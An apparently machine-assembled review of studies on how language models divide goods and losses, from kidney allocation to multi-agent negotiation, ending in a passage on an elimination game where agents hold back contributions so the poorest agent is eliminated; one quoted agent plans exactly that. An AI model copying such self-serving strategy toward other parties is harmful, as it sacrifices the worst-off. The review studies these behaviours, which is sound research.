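*Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) reports how 246 parents divided tokens that determined two children's payoffs, and fits a parameter equivalent to 1 − η for each parent. It classes 12.6% of them as Rawlsian, meaning they raised the worse-off child's payoff as far as possible, and 10.6% as utilitarian. The rest fell in between. When several divisions gave the same highest total, the utilitarian parents often chose the most equal one.

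The same language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates a model's preferences together with its tendency to make errors. Without the error estimate, a utilitarian model that often miscalculated might look like one with a mild concern for the worse off.

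Fitting η also assumes that one formula can describe the choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) lists conditions for reading choices as preferences, including that preferences must not be circular and that adding a third option must not change the relative odds of choosing the first two.

Models can fail such tests. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The gap between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests as diagnostics, not as evidence that a model has a stable utility function. An η fitted to a model's choices is likewise best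 read as a summary of how the model behaved in one test.

Parameters from bargaining games cannot replace η. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that Google's Gemma model has an aversion of 0.45 to getting less than its partner and 0.54 to getting more. An agent dividing electricity among three households gets no share itself, so neither number applies to its task.

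### Stated values, advice and allocations

Asking a model about its values is easier than inferring them, but its answers may not predict what it does. In a library funding example in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), one model response praises equal internet access for promoting social justice, while another says that giving the money to busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable". Both can be reasonable advice, but a library with one budget has to choose between them.

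Abels and colleagues compared models' answers on 15 standard preference tests with their behaviour in three games that set private gain against the common good. The test answers did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but behaviour in one game partly predicted behaviour in the others. Observing a model on tasks that involve allocating losses is therefore a better way to learn how it will allocate them than using preference tests.

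### Dividing goods

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to find the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. They gave each model every problem 100 times and compared the answers with those people gave in a 2007 study.

In one example, the first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

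| First person gets | Second person gets | Values received | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | Utilitarian; prioritarian with η up to about 2.1 |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | Leximin |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | Perfect equality |

The last division wastes good 2, and both people would be better off under the second. People often accept such waste for equality. In one problem where only one division was perfectly equal, people chose it in 32.6% of their answers. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

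This clearly differs from how people choose, but not from the four principles. The equal division in that problem was also wasteful, since someone could have gained without anyone else losing, so prioritarians and leximin agents would reject it as firmly as utilitarians would.

In another problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money, and one division leaves each with exactly 45. Raising the total from 135 to the maximum of 140 leaves one person with at most 5. The equal division is best under leximin and under the prioritarian principle with an η of 0.1 or more. People proposed the equal division in 55.1% of answers, GPT-4o in 8% and Gemini in 2%. Claude and Llama never proposed it.

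The models were not consistently utilitarian. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of divisions instead of asking for one, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal option in more than 60% of answers to each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70% of its answers overall. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it.

The models' explanations suggest why the format mattered. The models often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total. Finding an equal division takes more search, since there are 1,024 ways to allocate five goods when each can go to one of three people or be discarded. The high totals from GPT-4o and Claude may therefore reflect an easy procedure more than a preference for high totals.

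Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested three of the same models on a much larger set of randomly generated problems. They told the models to divide goods "fairly" and compared the results with a standard algorithm that maximises the product of the values people place on their own shares. Maximising a product is equivalent to maximising a sum of logarithms, so this algorithm is prioritarian with an η of 1.

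| | Share of the highest possible total | Score for avoiding envy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Prioritarian algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The envy score is 100% if nobody would prefer another person's bundle after one item is removed from it. The models' allocations came closer to the highest total than the algorithm's did, but were much less fair. This fits the utilitarian principle best, but a prioritarian with a low η would also accept some loss of equality for a higher total, and Cookson and colleagues did not estimate η.

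### Putting the model in the recipient's place

An agent acting for a household has to decide whether its share is acceptable. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in September 2026 on models including GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one case, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and its own share at $73. That is more than a quarter of the total, but the pirate might still prefer someone else's share.

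Han and colleagues gave the models the same questions that 150 people had answered. When the pirates in the questions could see everyone's bundle, people accepted 86% of a set of roughly proportional shares, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. Most models were stricter than people except when nobody had reason to envy anyone else.

The models were also more willing than people to trade. When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. But a substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

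The models were judging their own shares instead of ranking outcomes for the whole group, so these choices do not reveal a distributive principle. They do suggest that if every household had an agent that rejected most imperfect shares, the agents could fail to agree on any plan during a shortage.

### Productivity and inequality

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model assigned a series of questions to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The researchers treated each assignment as a job opportunity, so a recipient's welfare was the number of questions it received. They measured productivity by correct answers relative to cost, and fairness on a scale from 0, when one recipient got every question, to 1, when all got the same number.

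| Allocator | Fairness | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 |
| Rule favouring the most productive | 0.25 | 122.2 |
| Rule favouring whoever has received least | 0.96 | 38.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation", but their results only weakly support this. No model reached 60% of the simple productivity rule's score, and Grok 4 did worse than the simple fairness rule on both fairness and productivity. Choosing between the two rules by coin toss before each run would average 0.60 on fairness and 80.5 on productivity, which is more productive than any model and fairer than all but two.

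Part of the gap may exist because the models could see only the three most recent turns. Some models also relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings. GPT-5 and other highly rated chat models tended to favour recipients with good initial ratings over those that performed well. This made the allocations unequal without making them very productive.

The word "utilitarian" is also doubtful here. If welfare is the number of questions a recipient gets, giving a question to one recipient instead of another doesn't change total welfare. Only the people who want the answers benefit from higher productivity, and the fairness score leaves them out.

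### One kidney and two patients

Of these studies, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) presents the case closest to an unavoidable loss. Two patients need a kidney and only one can have it. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or use drugs. The respondent can give the kidney to either patient or leave the choice to chance.

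Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models in August 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 4 Scout. They ran seven of the 12 with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| | Chose Patient A |
|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | 67.6% |
| Models without reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with reasoning | 9.4% |

Most models almost always left the choice to chance, but Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose Patient A. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it chose Patient B about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

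The models held Patient B almost exactly as responsible for his or her behaviour as people did, with an average rating of 4.43 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.42 for people. But they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as much more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Their choices were therefore consistent with their stated view of fairness.

None of the four principles gives a reason to favour Patient A, because the patients have the same medical prospects. All four permit a lottery, and the ex ante versions of the prioritarian principle and leximin require one. The people who chose Patient A also assumed that those who contribute to their own misfortune have a weaker claim.

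Models sometimes do apply that idea. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which had 14 models divide money among claimants, finds that the stated cause of a person's need changed the amounts several times more than any demographic difference did. One possible reason for the difference from the kidney study is that money is divisible, so a model can give someone less without giving them nothing. The kidney study also offered chance as an explicit option, an easy way to avoid judging between patients.

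### Rare diseases and limited budgets

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, August 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, on 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two medically defensible actions that promoted different values, such as benefiting the patient and sharing scarce resources justly. The models answered with a single letter.

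When one of the actions promoted justice, the models chose it 57% (Qwen3-14B) to 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time. Most of these choices favored equal distribution, and fewer favored meeting the greatest need or correcting disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models put equal distribution ahead of patient benefit and pay too little attention to how ill people are.

The study's category of equal distribution is broad enough to include whether a treatment costing, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A utilitarian might refuse that treatment too, because the money could do more good for other patients. The study therefore cannot distinguish a preference for equal shares from a preference for the greatest total benefit. It also does not compare the models with people, so doctors or patients might have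 made similar choices.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Models appear utilitarian when they divide goods but favour equal chances when they allocate a kidney. These findings are compatible because the total benefit depends on who gets what in the first task but not in the second. A model would produce both patterns if it raised the total benefit where it could and otherwise treated people equally. Many of the utilitarian parents behaved this way.

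Dickerson and colleagues found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) that models rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues found the opposite in their own kidney study, which they attribute to their patients being identical in every respect except past behaviour. The two results are consistent with this explanation, because a model has more reasons to prefer one patient when patients differ in other ways.

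The explanation is still unproven, because none of these studies gave the same models both kinds of task. In a better test, a model would give one kidney to either a badly off patient who would gain five good years or a better-off patient who would gain eight. The utilitarian principle favours the second patient, while leximin favours the first if that patient would otherwise end up worst off. A model that still chose at random would be giving equal chances priority over both principles.

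| Study | What was at stake | Closest principle | What the study cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Khanna, models propose a division | Benefits | Utilitarian | A utilitarian aim and an easy procedure |
| Hosseini and Khanna, GPT-4o and Claude choose from a menu | Benefits | None of the four; perfect equality | |
| Cookson and colleagues | Benefits | Utilitarian | Utilitarian and prioritarian with a low η |
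| Han and colleagues | Benefits | None | All four |
| Shi and colleagues | Benefits | Utilitarian, weakly | Utilitarian aims and trust in ratings |
| Hosseini and colleagues | One patient goes without a kidney | Equal chances | All four, since each permits a lottery |
| Zhao and colleagues | Treatment for one patient or resources for others | Equal distribution | Utilitarian and equal shares |
| *FairFund-Bench* | Benefits | None of the four; cause of need | |

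No row favours the prioritarian principle or leximin, but this is weak evidence against them, since few of the tasks required a choice between a small loss to the worst-off and a larger loss to someone else. All of these studies also predate the models released in late 2026. The evidence on dividing goods is especially dated. Newer models may be better at finding equal divisions, but GPT-4o's results don't show whether newer models would choose such divisions.

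### Rewording and persuasion

Some results hold when the wording or scenario changes. In the kidney study, models still favoured chance when the option read "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". Cookson and colleagues found that results differed little between siblings dividing heirlooms and teams dividing machines.

Other changes matter more. Hosseini and Khanna found that the order of the goods or people could affect the division. In the pirate study, models were less likely to approve of a share when asked whether it was "fair" instead of "acceptable". One version of Claude Haiku always chose at random between kidney patients but favoured the non-smoker in 85% of trials about hip replacements, which may be reasonable because smoking complicates recovery from that surgery.

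Who makes the decision can also matter. In the rare disease cases, the odds that OpenAI's GPT models would respect a patient's autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues also say that committees lead models to favour justice, but they have little evidence for this. Of the 357 responses to cases involving justice, 324 concerned committees, leaving only 33 for comparison.

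Shi and colleagues tried to persuade ten of their models to allocate more equally. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised the average fairness score by 0.08 and lowered productivity by 6.3. Promising a reward had a similar effect, while appeals to fairness as a norm or an intrinsic value raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 changed most under threat; its fairness score rose from 0.49 to 0.72 and its productivity fell from 69 to 51.

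Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation lowered its fairness score from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised its productivity. An operator who shortened an agent's answers to save money could therefore unintentionally change who got the work.

Instructions do not always work, however. When Hosseini and Khanna told models to care about reducing inequality, GPT-4o produced the most equal division only about 17% of the time, and the other models did worse. Cookson and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o and Gemini by stating the goal as a mathematical problem and leaving out the word "fair", but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still tended to favour the total. For an agent managing a shortage, a formula is probably safer than a general request for fairness, as long as the operator checks that the model can apply it.

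### Gains and losses

People often judge burdens differently from benefits. Hosseini and Khanna mention this difference as a limitation of research on human preferences, but their own experiments cover only benefits. The kidney and rare disease studies involve patients who may deteriorate without treatment, but neither study presents the same choice once as a gain and once as a loss.

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked models to choose between two people for either a favourable or an unfavourable outcome. Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026) gives promotions and college admissions as examples of favourable outcomes, and layoffs, evictions and deportations as examples of unfavourable ones. But Rozado was testing whether gender and ethnicity influenced the choice, not how models weigh a loss to a poor person against a larger loss to a rich one.

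The household example suggests a direct test:

- **Gain version:** A is at 5, B at 14 and C at 52. The model can give A 4 units or C 8.
- **Loss version:** A is at 9, B at 14 and C at 60. The model must take 4 units from A or 8 from C.

In both versions, the model chooses between final levels of (9, 14, 52), the result of Plan 2, and (5, 14, 60), the result of Plan 1. The four principles rank final levels, so each should give the same answer both times. A model might still help A in the gain version, because A is worst off, and take from A in the loss version, because that is the smaller loss. How it divides benefits would then be a poor guide to what it would do in a power cut.

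## How groups of language models allocate losses

Language models in a group do not always choose as they would alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or even overturn individual preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the size of the group. So the way one model divides goods or assigns a kidney may not predict which of the household plans five models would choose if they had to agree.

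In some experiments, a group of agents discusses a principle or an allocation that affects other people, while in others the agents play a game in which each can lose something.

### Choosing a principle behind the veil

Harsanyi thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would maximise average utility, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) experimentally tested Rawls's prediction that a group would agree unanimously and choose his difference principle. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argued that a philosopher reasoning alone may be unable to foresee how people with different lives and values would settle the question through discussion and compromise.

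The experiment used groups of five students. Each student first ranked four principles for distributing income:

- the highest possible income for the worst-off person
- the highest average income
- the highest average income above a guaranteed floor
- the highest average income with a limit on the gap between rich and poor

The students then practised for four rounds. In each round, a student picked a principle, drew an income class at random and received one dollar for every $10,000 of income. Finally, each group discussed the principles for at least five minutes and tried to agree on one, knowing that its choice would set everyone's pay, with higher stakes than in the practice rounds. If the group could not agree unanimously, a random draw decided its members' pay.

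In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They told the agents to behave like college students, gave each a symbolic bank balance instead of money, and had them speak in turn for up to ten rounds before a secret ballot. They used only Google's Gemini 2.5 models in the main comparison, then tried three other American models and three Chinese ones.

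| Principle the group chose | Students | Gemini 2.5 | Other US models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest income for the worst-off | 1 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest average above a floor | 23 | 29 | 21 | 15 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Number of groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Of 34 groups of students, 23 chose to guarantee a minimum and then maximize the average. Groups of Gemini agents chose this principle more often, in 29 of 33 cases. Only one student group chose the principle Rawls predicted, and only one chose Harsanyi's. With so few groups, the difference between students and agents could be partly chance. The original result is well known, so it may also have been in the models' training data.

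The choice of model made a clearer difference. Gemini groups never chose to maximise the lowest income, while groups of Chinese models did so almost as often as they chose a floor. The language of the instructions also mattered. Deck and colleagues found that 30 of 34 groups chose the floor principle when instructed in English, 27 in Mandarin and 17 in Spanish. Fifteen of the Spanish-speaking groups reached no agreement. An operator who translated the instructions for a new market could therefore change which principle the agents chose or whether they reached agreement.

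Agents from a single model family also lack the variety of participants that made group discussion informative for Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Deck and colleagues found that the agents' individual rankings converged on the group's choice much more strongly than the students' did. Agreement among five similar models is weaker evidence for a principle than agreement among five different people.

Even a unanimous vote for the floor principle would leave much of the household case undecided, because the choice of plan depends on the level of the floor. A wellbeing floor of 5 selects Plan 1, a floor of 9 selects Plan 2, and a floor of 10 selects Plan 4. Deck and colleagues count groups by the principle they chose, so two groups that wanted very different floors count as agreeing.

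The students and agents also chose among distributions of income. A utilitarian who believes money matters less to the rich has a reason to want a floor under incomes, so the vote is not evidence against maximising total wellbeing.

### Discussing harm for the greater good

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, a set of dilemmas in which harming someone would benefit more people. The harm was direct in the "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and indirect in the "impersonal" ones, such as flipping a switch. Each model rated the acceptability of the harmful act from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

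Discussion made the models more willing to accept direct harm. In the personal dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly in the impersonal dilemmas. All six models shifted, although GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three.

Human groups shift in the same direction. According to the most detailed study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, this happens because people in groups pay more attention to consequences. The causes seem to vary between models. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when breaking it did the most good. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to actions with the worst overall outcomes, which a utilitarian would reject. Some of the shift may therefore be a greater readiness to approve of acting, whatever the results.

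The paper's title also suggests a contrast with the other distributive principles, but the dilemmas can't test that contrast. Suppose six people would all have enough and be equally well off if they lived, and an agent can let either one or five of them die. All four principles favour letting one die. The objection to killing one to save five comes from a moral rule against harming people, which none of the four principles contains.

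So the study gives a reason to expect groups of agents to be more willing than single agents to impose a loss on someone, but little reason to expect them to choose Plan 1 over Plan 4. Keshmirian and colleagues mention a study of human groups in which discussing how to allocate scarce resources led to less equal distributions that benefited the least well-off. If discussion had the same effect on models, it would move them away from Plan 1.

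### Negotiating over hospital patients

A more direct test is to tell an agent which principle to follow and then make it negotiate. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents divided a hospital's intensive care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgical slots among eight patients. The first agent could consult documents setting out one ethical theory. The second was given either no theory or instructions to favour some demographic groups over clinical need. After three rounds of argument, each agent submitted its own final allocation. The researchers used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 and repeated the debate for 50 sets of patients.

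They scored every allocation on a measure for each theory. These are three of the scores for the first agent when its partner had no theory:

| Theory the agent was told to follow | Expected survival (utilitarian) | Lowest share of needs met (Rawlsian) | Inequality, where lower is better (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
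| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

None of the agents told to be utilitarian, Rawlsian or egalitarian came first on the measure that matched its theory. The prioritarian agent beat the utilitarian agent on expected survival and the Rawlsian agent on the outcome for the worst-served patient. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models tend towards prioritarianism whichever theory they are given.

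The scores are too crude to support that conclusion. A need counts as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource, so one dose of a drug counts as much as a full course. An agent that gave every patient a little of everything would do well on all three measures, which may be what the prioritarian agents did. The survival scores are also higher than the published method allows. With eight patients whose chances of survival average one half, the total should average no more than about 4.

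Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an agent will follow a principle it has been given. They are consistent with the finding that models told to reduce inequality often failed to produce the most equal division.

The agents' allocations also remained far apart after negotiation. When the Rawlsian agent faced the biased partner, its allocation met 59% of the worst-served patient's needs, down from 67% with the neutral partner. The biased agent's final allocation met only 6%. A hospital would still have had to choose between the two allocations, although Chaki and colleagues describe fairness as emerging from such exchanges.

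### A game about who is eliminated

In Chen's benchmark, IABench-CA, the agents themselves bear the losses. They had nothing of their own at stake in the dilemmas and the hospital negotiation, and played only for symbolic money in the veil-of-ignorance experiment. In the benchmark, three agents hold private resources and have three rounds to contribute a combined target amount to a common fund. Contributions stay in the fund. If the fund reaches the target, the game ends and the surviving agents keep what they have left. If the fund is still short after the third round, all surviving agents are eliminated.

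What happens after an earlier round falls short depends on one of five rules:

- **All or nothing:** nobody is eliminated before the end.
- **Random:** the game eliminates one agent by lot.
- **Vote:** the agents vote on whom to eliminate.
- **Regressive:** the agent with the least left is eliminated.
- **Progressive:** the agent with the most left is eliminated.

Elimination stands for measures such as throttling or shutdown. The group loses an eliminated agent's remaining resources, so the survivors have less to cover the losses with.

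Chen tested all 19 ways the three agents could hold 12 whole units between them, each with every target from 1 to 12, for 228 situations. Seven models played each situation under each rule several times, for 33,924 games in total. Within a situation, the instructions differed only in the passage that stated the rule.

### Holdings of 1, 5 and 6

In Chen's main test case, X, Y and Z hold 1, 5 and 6 units, and the fund's target is 10. All three can survive. If X contributes 1, Y contributes 4 and Z contributes 5, the fund reaches its target and Y and Z have one unit left each.

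Under the regressive rule, Y and Z can instead contribute nothing in the first round. The rule then eliminates X, which has the least. Y and Z hold 11 units and can fill the fund by themselves, but this leaves them with 1 unit between them instead of 2.

The agents might hold back anyway because paying first is risky. Elimination depends on what each agent has left after paying, so if Y paid all 5 of its units and the others paid nothing, Y would have the least and would be eliminated instead of X. X can't save itself by paying its single unit, because the fund would still be 9 short. An agent that expects the others to hold back can't fill the fund alone, and Y and Z are safe if they hold back too.

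Suppose all three pay nothing in the first round, and the survivors then fill the fund if they can. The number of agents eliminated depends on the rule.

| Rule | Eliminated first | Units the survivors hold | Total eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Nobody | 12 | 0 |
| Regressive | X | 11 | 1 |
| Progressive | Z | 6 | 3 |
| Random or vote | X, Y or Z | 11, 7 or 6 | 1 if X goes first, otherwise 3 |

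The progressive rule does the most harm here because losing Z also means losing half of the group's resources, and X and Y cannot reach 10 with the remaining 6 units. The regressive rule is less deadly once a round has failed, but its main fault is that Y and Z are safe even when the group fails.

### What the models did

The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated under each rule. The last column gives the percentage of games under the regressive rule in which the agent with the fewest resources was eliminated.

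| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Regressive | Progressive | Poorest eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 | 41 |
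| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 | 63 |

Changing only the rule shifted the elimination rate by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The regressive rule was not clearly the safest for any model in any of the 228 situations. In GPT-4.1 mini's games with high targets, the richer agents contributed 52% of what they had, while the poorest contributed 81%. The poorest agent was eliminated in the first round 265 times, the middle agent 87 times and the richest 7 times.

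The progressive rule, which eliminates the richest agent when a round fails, was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the deadliest for four of the other models. It protects the group when the richest agent can fill the fund alone, because that agent then has a strong reason to contribute. In many games, the richest agent could not or did not fill it. GPT-4.1 mini's agents often tried to avoid ending a round as the richest instead of trying to reach the target. When a round failed, eliminating the richest agent removed 3.7 units on average, and the survivors could still cover the shortfall in only 33% of games, compared with 96% under the regressive rule.

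People who apply the prioritarian principle or leximin to protect the worst-off judge a rule by how the parties end up, so they have no special reason to favor a rule that places the burden on the richest. Groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku lost more than twice as many agents under the progressive rule as under the regressive one.

The vote did the most damage in groups of GPT-5.1 agents. On average, these groups contributed only 5% of the target in the first round because the agents were saving their resources to bargain with. They voted out both rich and poor members, and each elimination made the target harder to reach.

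The all-or-nothing rule was the safest for six of the seven models, and five of them never failed under it. With Gemini 3 Pro, the rule eliminated 41% of the agents, because holding back has no consequences until the last round, when it is too late. An operator could not have predicted this from the other models. All seven models predate those released in late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

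### Hiding who will bear the loss

Chen also tested whether it matters that the instructions name the loser. For this test, GPT-5.1 played 17 of the situations under the regressive rule. In some games, the instructions left out the sentence saying that the poorest agent would be eliminated, but the game still worked the same way.

| Version of the regressive rule | Games in which the poorest was eliminated |
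|---|---|
| One round, poorest named | 81% |
| One round, nobody named | 22% |
| Three rounds, poorest named | 87% |
| Three rounds, nobody named | 65% |
| Three rounds, poorest named in neutral wording | 84% |

In the one-round games, removing the name also raised the average payment from 29% of the target to 129%. The share of games in which the poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81% to 22%, but the number of agents eliminated fell by only about 0.4 per game. So in roughly 20 games out of every 100, another agent was eliminated instead of the poorest, which can happen when an agent pays so generously that it ends up with the least.

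With three rounds, most of the protection disappeared. Once the agents had seen an elimination, they inferred whom the rule targeted in 65% of their written reasoning. Hiding the rule's name also raised the elimination rate under the progressive rule by 29 percentage points, because the richest agent no longer knew that it needed to pay to avoid elimination.

Chen concludes that naming the loser, rather than the payoffs, causes the targeting. A simpler explanation is that when agents know the poorest will lose, the others know they are safe, whereas agents that don't know the rule must worry about themselves. This would explain why targeting returned when the agents worked out the rule, and why neutral wording, which still revealed who would lose, made almost no difference.

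On this reading, omitting the sentence worked like a thin veil of ignorance. The agents paid because any of them might have been in X's position, not because they had become kinder to X. Operators can use this effect only while they can keep the rule secret, which in Chen's games was about one round.

### Whether the eliminations reveal a preference

The instructions told each agent to survive and become the richest, so an agent that holds back while X goes may be doing what it was told. This is one reason to doubt that the results show that language models prefer to put losses on the poorest.

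Chen tested this by changing GPT-5.1's goal. The poorest agent was eliminated in 87% of games under the competitive goal, 78% when the goal was only to survive, and 68% under a cooperative goal. The competitive instruction therefore explains some of the targeting but not most of it. Agents told only to survive still have a reason to hold back, so even these results don't show how the model would rank the outcomes if it had nothing at stake.

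The losses were also avoidable, because the target never exceeded the 12 units that the group held, so all three agents could survive in every situation. In the case of 1, 5 and 6, all four principles favour full survival over eliminating X, so a group's decision to eliminate X does not show which principle it was closest to.

Utilitarian, prioritarian and leximin agents would all remove X if they had to remove exactly one of the three, so making the loss unavoidable would not be enough to distinguish the principles. A better test would ask a group of agents with no stake in the outcome to choose between Plans 1, 2 and 4, on which the principles disagree.

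Some of the behaviour may also be error. In one game, the agents held 0, 2 and 10 units and the target was 12. One of them explained that by paying nothing, "I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant and is eliminated". It planned to pay 12 units in the last round and survive as the sole winner, but no agent had 12 units, so the plan could not have worked.

The cooperative results need the same caution. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied models in a similar game, in which a group must reach a target to avoid a collective loss. When scripted partners made every contribution a waste, no model chose the best option, which was to contribute nothing, and two models kept contributing after the result was settled. The paper also notes that stating a target and a number of rounds may suggest an equal split, so a model that simply copies the split looks cooperative. The five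 models that never failed under Chen's all-or-nothing rule may have done something similar. But they cannot have followed a completely fixed habit, because they often failed under other rules.

### Games in which the principles agree

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader benchmark with a related limitation. It contains 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario is a game in which two players have two options each. Fifteen models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, played against copies of themselves.

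The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. The differences between models were largest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the best action for the pair in 98% of these scenarios, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%.

When the researchers added the payoffs to the story as numbers, models reached the highest total payoff less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, by 10.6 percentage points on average. This complicates the case for giving agents a formula, at least when they have payoffs of their own, because they may use the numbers to benefit themselves.

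Cobben and colleagues also gave the players ways to coordinate. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised the success rate by 31 points. Binding agreements raised it by only 3 points overall, and they increased crashes from 6% to 38% in Chicken, a game in which two players head for a collision and each wants the other to swerve. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve.

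These results show how often models fail to reach a good joint outcome, but they can rarely show which principle a model follows. Cobben and colleagues scored outcomes by the total payoff, by the lower of the two payoffs, and by a product that balances total and equality. The same outcomes scored best on all three measures in 90% of scenarios, including every scenario outside Chicken.

The games treat the two players alike, so when both do equally well by cooperating, the outcome with the highest total is usually also the best for whoever does worst. Chicken can be an exception. Suppose both players get 3 if both swerve, but if only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 6. The total is then higher when only one swerves, 7 instead of 6, but the lower payoff is 1 instead of 3.

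This conflict between total and minimum occurs in only 6.1% of the 379 Chicken scenarios, or about 23 of the benchmark's 1,535 scenarios. In another third of the Chicken scenarios, the totals tie and a model gets full credit for mutual swerving. Two agents that always reached the maximin outcome would therefore score about 98% on the utilitarian measure.

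## What a normative reference for groups of AI agents should encode

A benchmark doesn't need a full distributive principle if its games let everyone do well, because the principles then mostly agree. A normative reference for unavoidable losses must also rank outcomes in which someone does badly. Chen's benchmark, IABench-CA, has one of the few references for groups of agents written as a formula, but it leaves out these cases.

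### The reference in IABench-CA

In the benchmark's game, three agents must fill a common fund or face elimination. Chen compares each group of language models with simulated agents that play one of the game's equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A game may have several, and the reference is the one with the highest value of

(number of survivors, −exploitation)

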